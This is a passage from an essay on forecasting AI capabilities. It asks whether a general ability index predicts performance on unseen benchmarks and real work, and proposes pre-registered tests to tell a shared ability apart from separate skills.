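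This forecast depends on less integration than its dates suggest. An automated AI researcher only has to be superhuman in one field, and the group expects it to produce better AI systems that can do the rest. Even if every skill has to be developed separately, automated researchers could do that work quickly and cheaply, so broad ability could follow soon after a narrow breakthrough. But AI research itself requires several skills. Many people regard "research taste", the judgement about which ideas to pursue, as the main thing that still requires humans. If they are right and nothing can compensate for poor taste, faster programming will bring the date forward very little. Automated researchers would also need data from every field, and they couldn't produce some of it themselves, such as a year of a furniture maker's correspondence with its suppliers.

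### Predictions to register in advance

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored AI forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though slightly. This is a useful corrective, but it doesn't show why forecasters expected too little. They may have missed a link between abilities, or they may have underestimated how much developers would spend on each one. To find out which, forecasters would have to derive different predictions from the two explanations and register them before the results are known.

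A general index should predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has announced. To test this, an independent group could write a test on the rules of an invented auction and keep it secret. It would first reveal the scores of two models, say 27 per cent for one with an index of 150 and 60 per cent for one with an index of 164. Those scores give a difficulty of about 160 and an α of about 0.1. The first forecaster must then predict the other models' scores from their index values alone, so for a model at 170 she would predict σ(1), or 73 per cent. The second forecaster may use anything he knows about the companies' priorities and the models' scores in related fields.

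If her errors are no larger than her usual errors on familiar benchmarks, and his are no smaller than hers, that would be good evidence for a shared ability. If two models with the same index value score 40 and 85 per cent, and he predicted which would do better, separate skills would be the better explanation. Zhu's exercise with hidden benchmark scores was similar, but the benchmarks themselves were already public, and developers may well have trained for them.

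*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers a way to predict scores before any model has taken the test. It describes tasks and AI systems on the same set of scales, so a forecaster can compare what a task demands with what a system can do. If the method succeeds, it would show that a profile of several abilities can predict performance on new tasks, but not that a single number would be enough.

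A second prediction could test whether strength in one ability compensates for weakness in another. The group would choose pairs of models with the same general index, one balanced and one uneven, and give them jobs that require both of the abilities on which they differ. If strength does compensate for weakness, both models should complete about the same share of the jobs. If not, the balanced model should complete far more, as in the supplier contracts example, where the figures were 67 and 26 per cent. The forecasters would have to agree in advance on which abilities each job needs, because otherwise those who predicted wrongly could explain the result by adding another ability afterwards.

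Real work is a third source of predictions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch's staff made from some of their own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, using the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models. None met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index.

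This may be a failure of the index, or it may only mean that real work has a high difficulty on the same scale. In the second case, the first forecaster could still predict how the six models would rank and how much each further index point should add to their scores. The evidence would count against her if a model with a lower index did consistently better at the work, or if the index rose by 14 points in a year and the scores on these tasks did not change.

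The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab proposes to test its four axes by fitting them to an older set of scores and checking the resulting forecasts against later releases. It also intends to track its current predictions, which is a stricter test because nobody can adjust the method to fit results that don't yet exist. Its earliest forecast is that AI will match domain experts in fluid intelligence in spring 2027. Its agentic forecasts will be harder to score until people have taken the same tests as the models.
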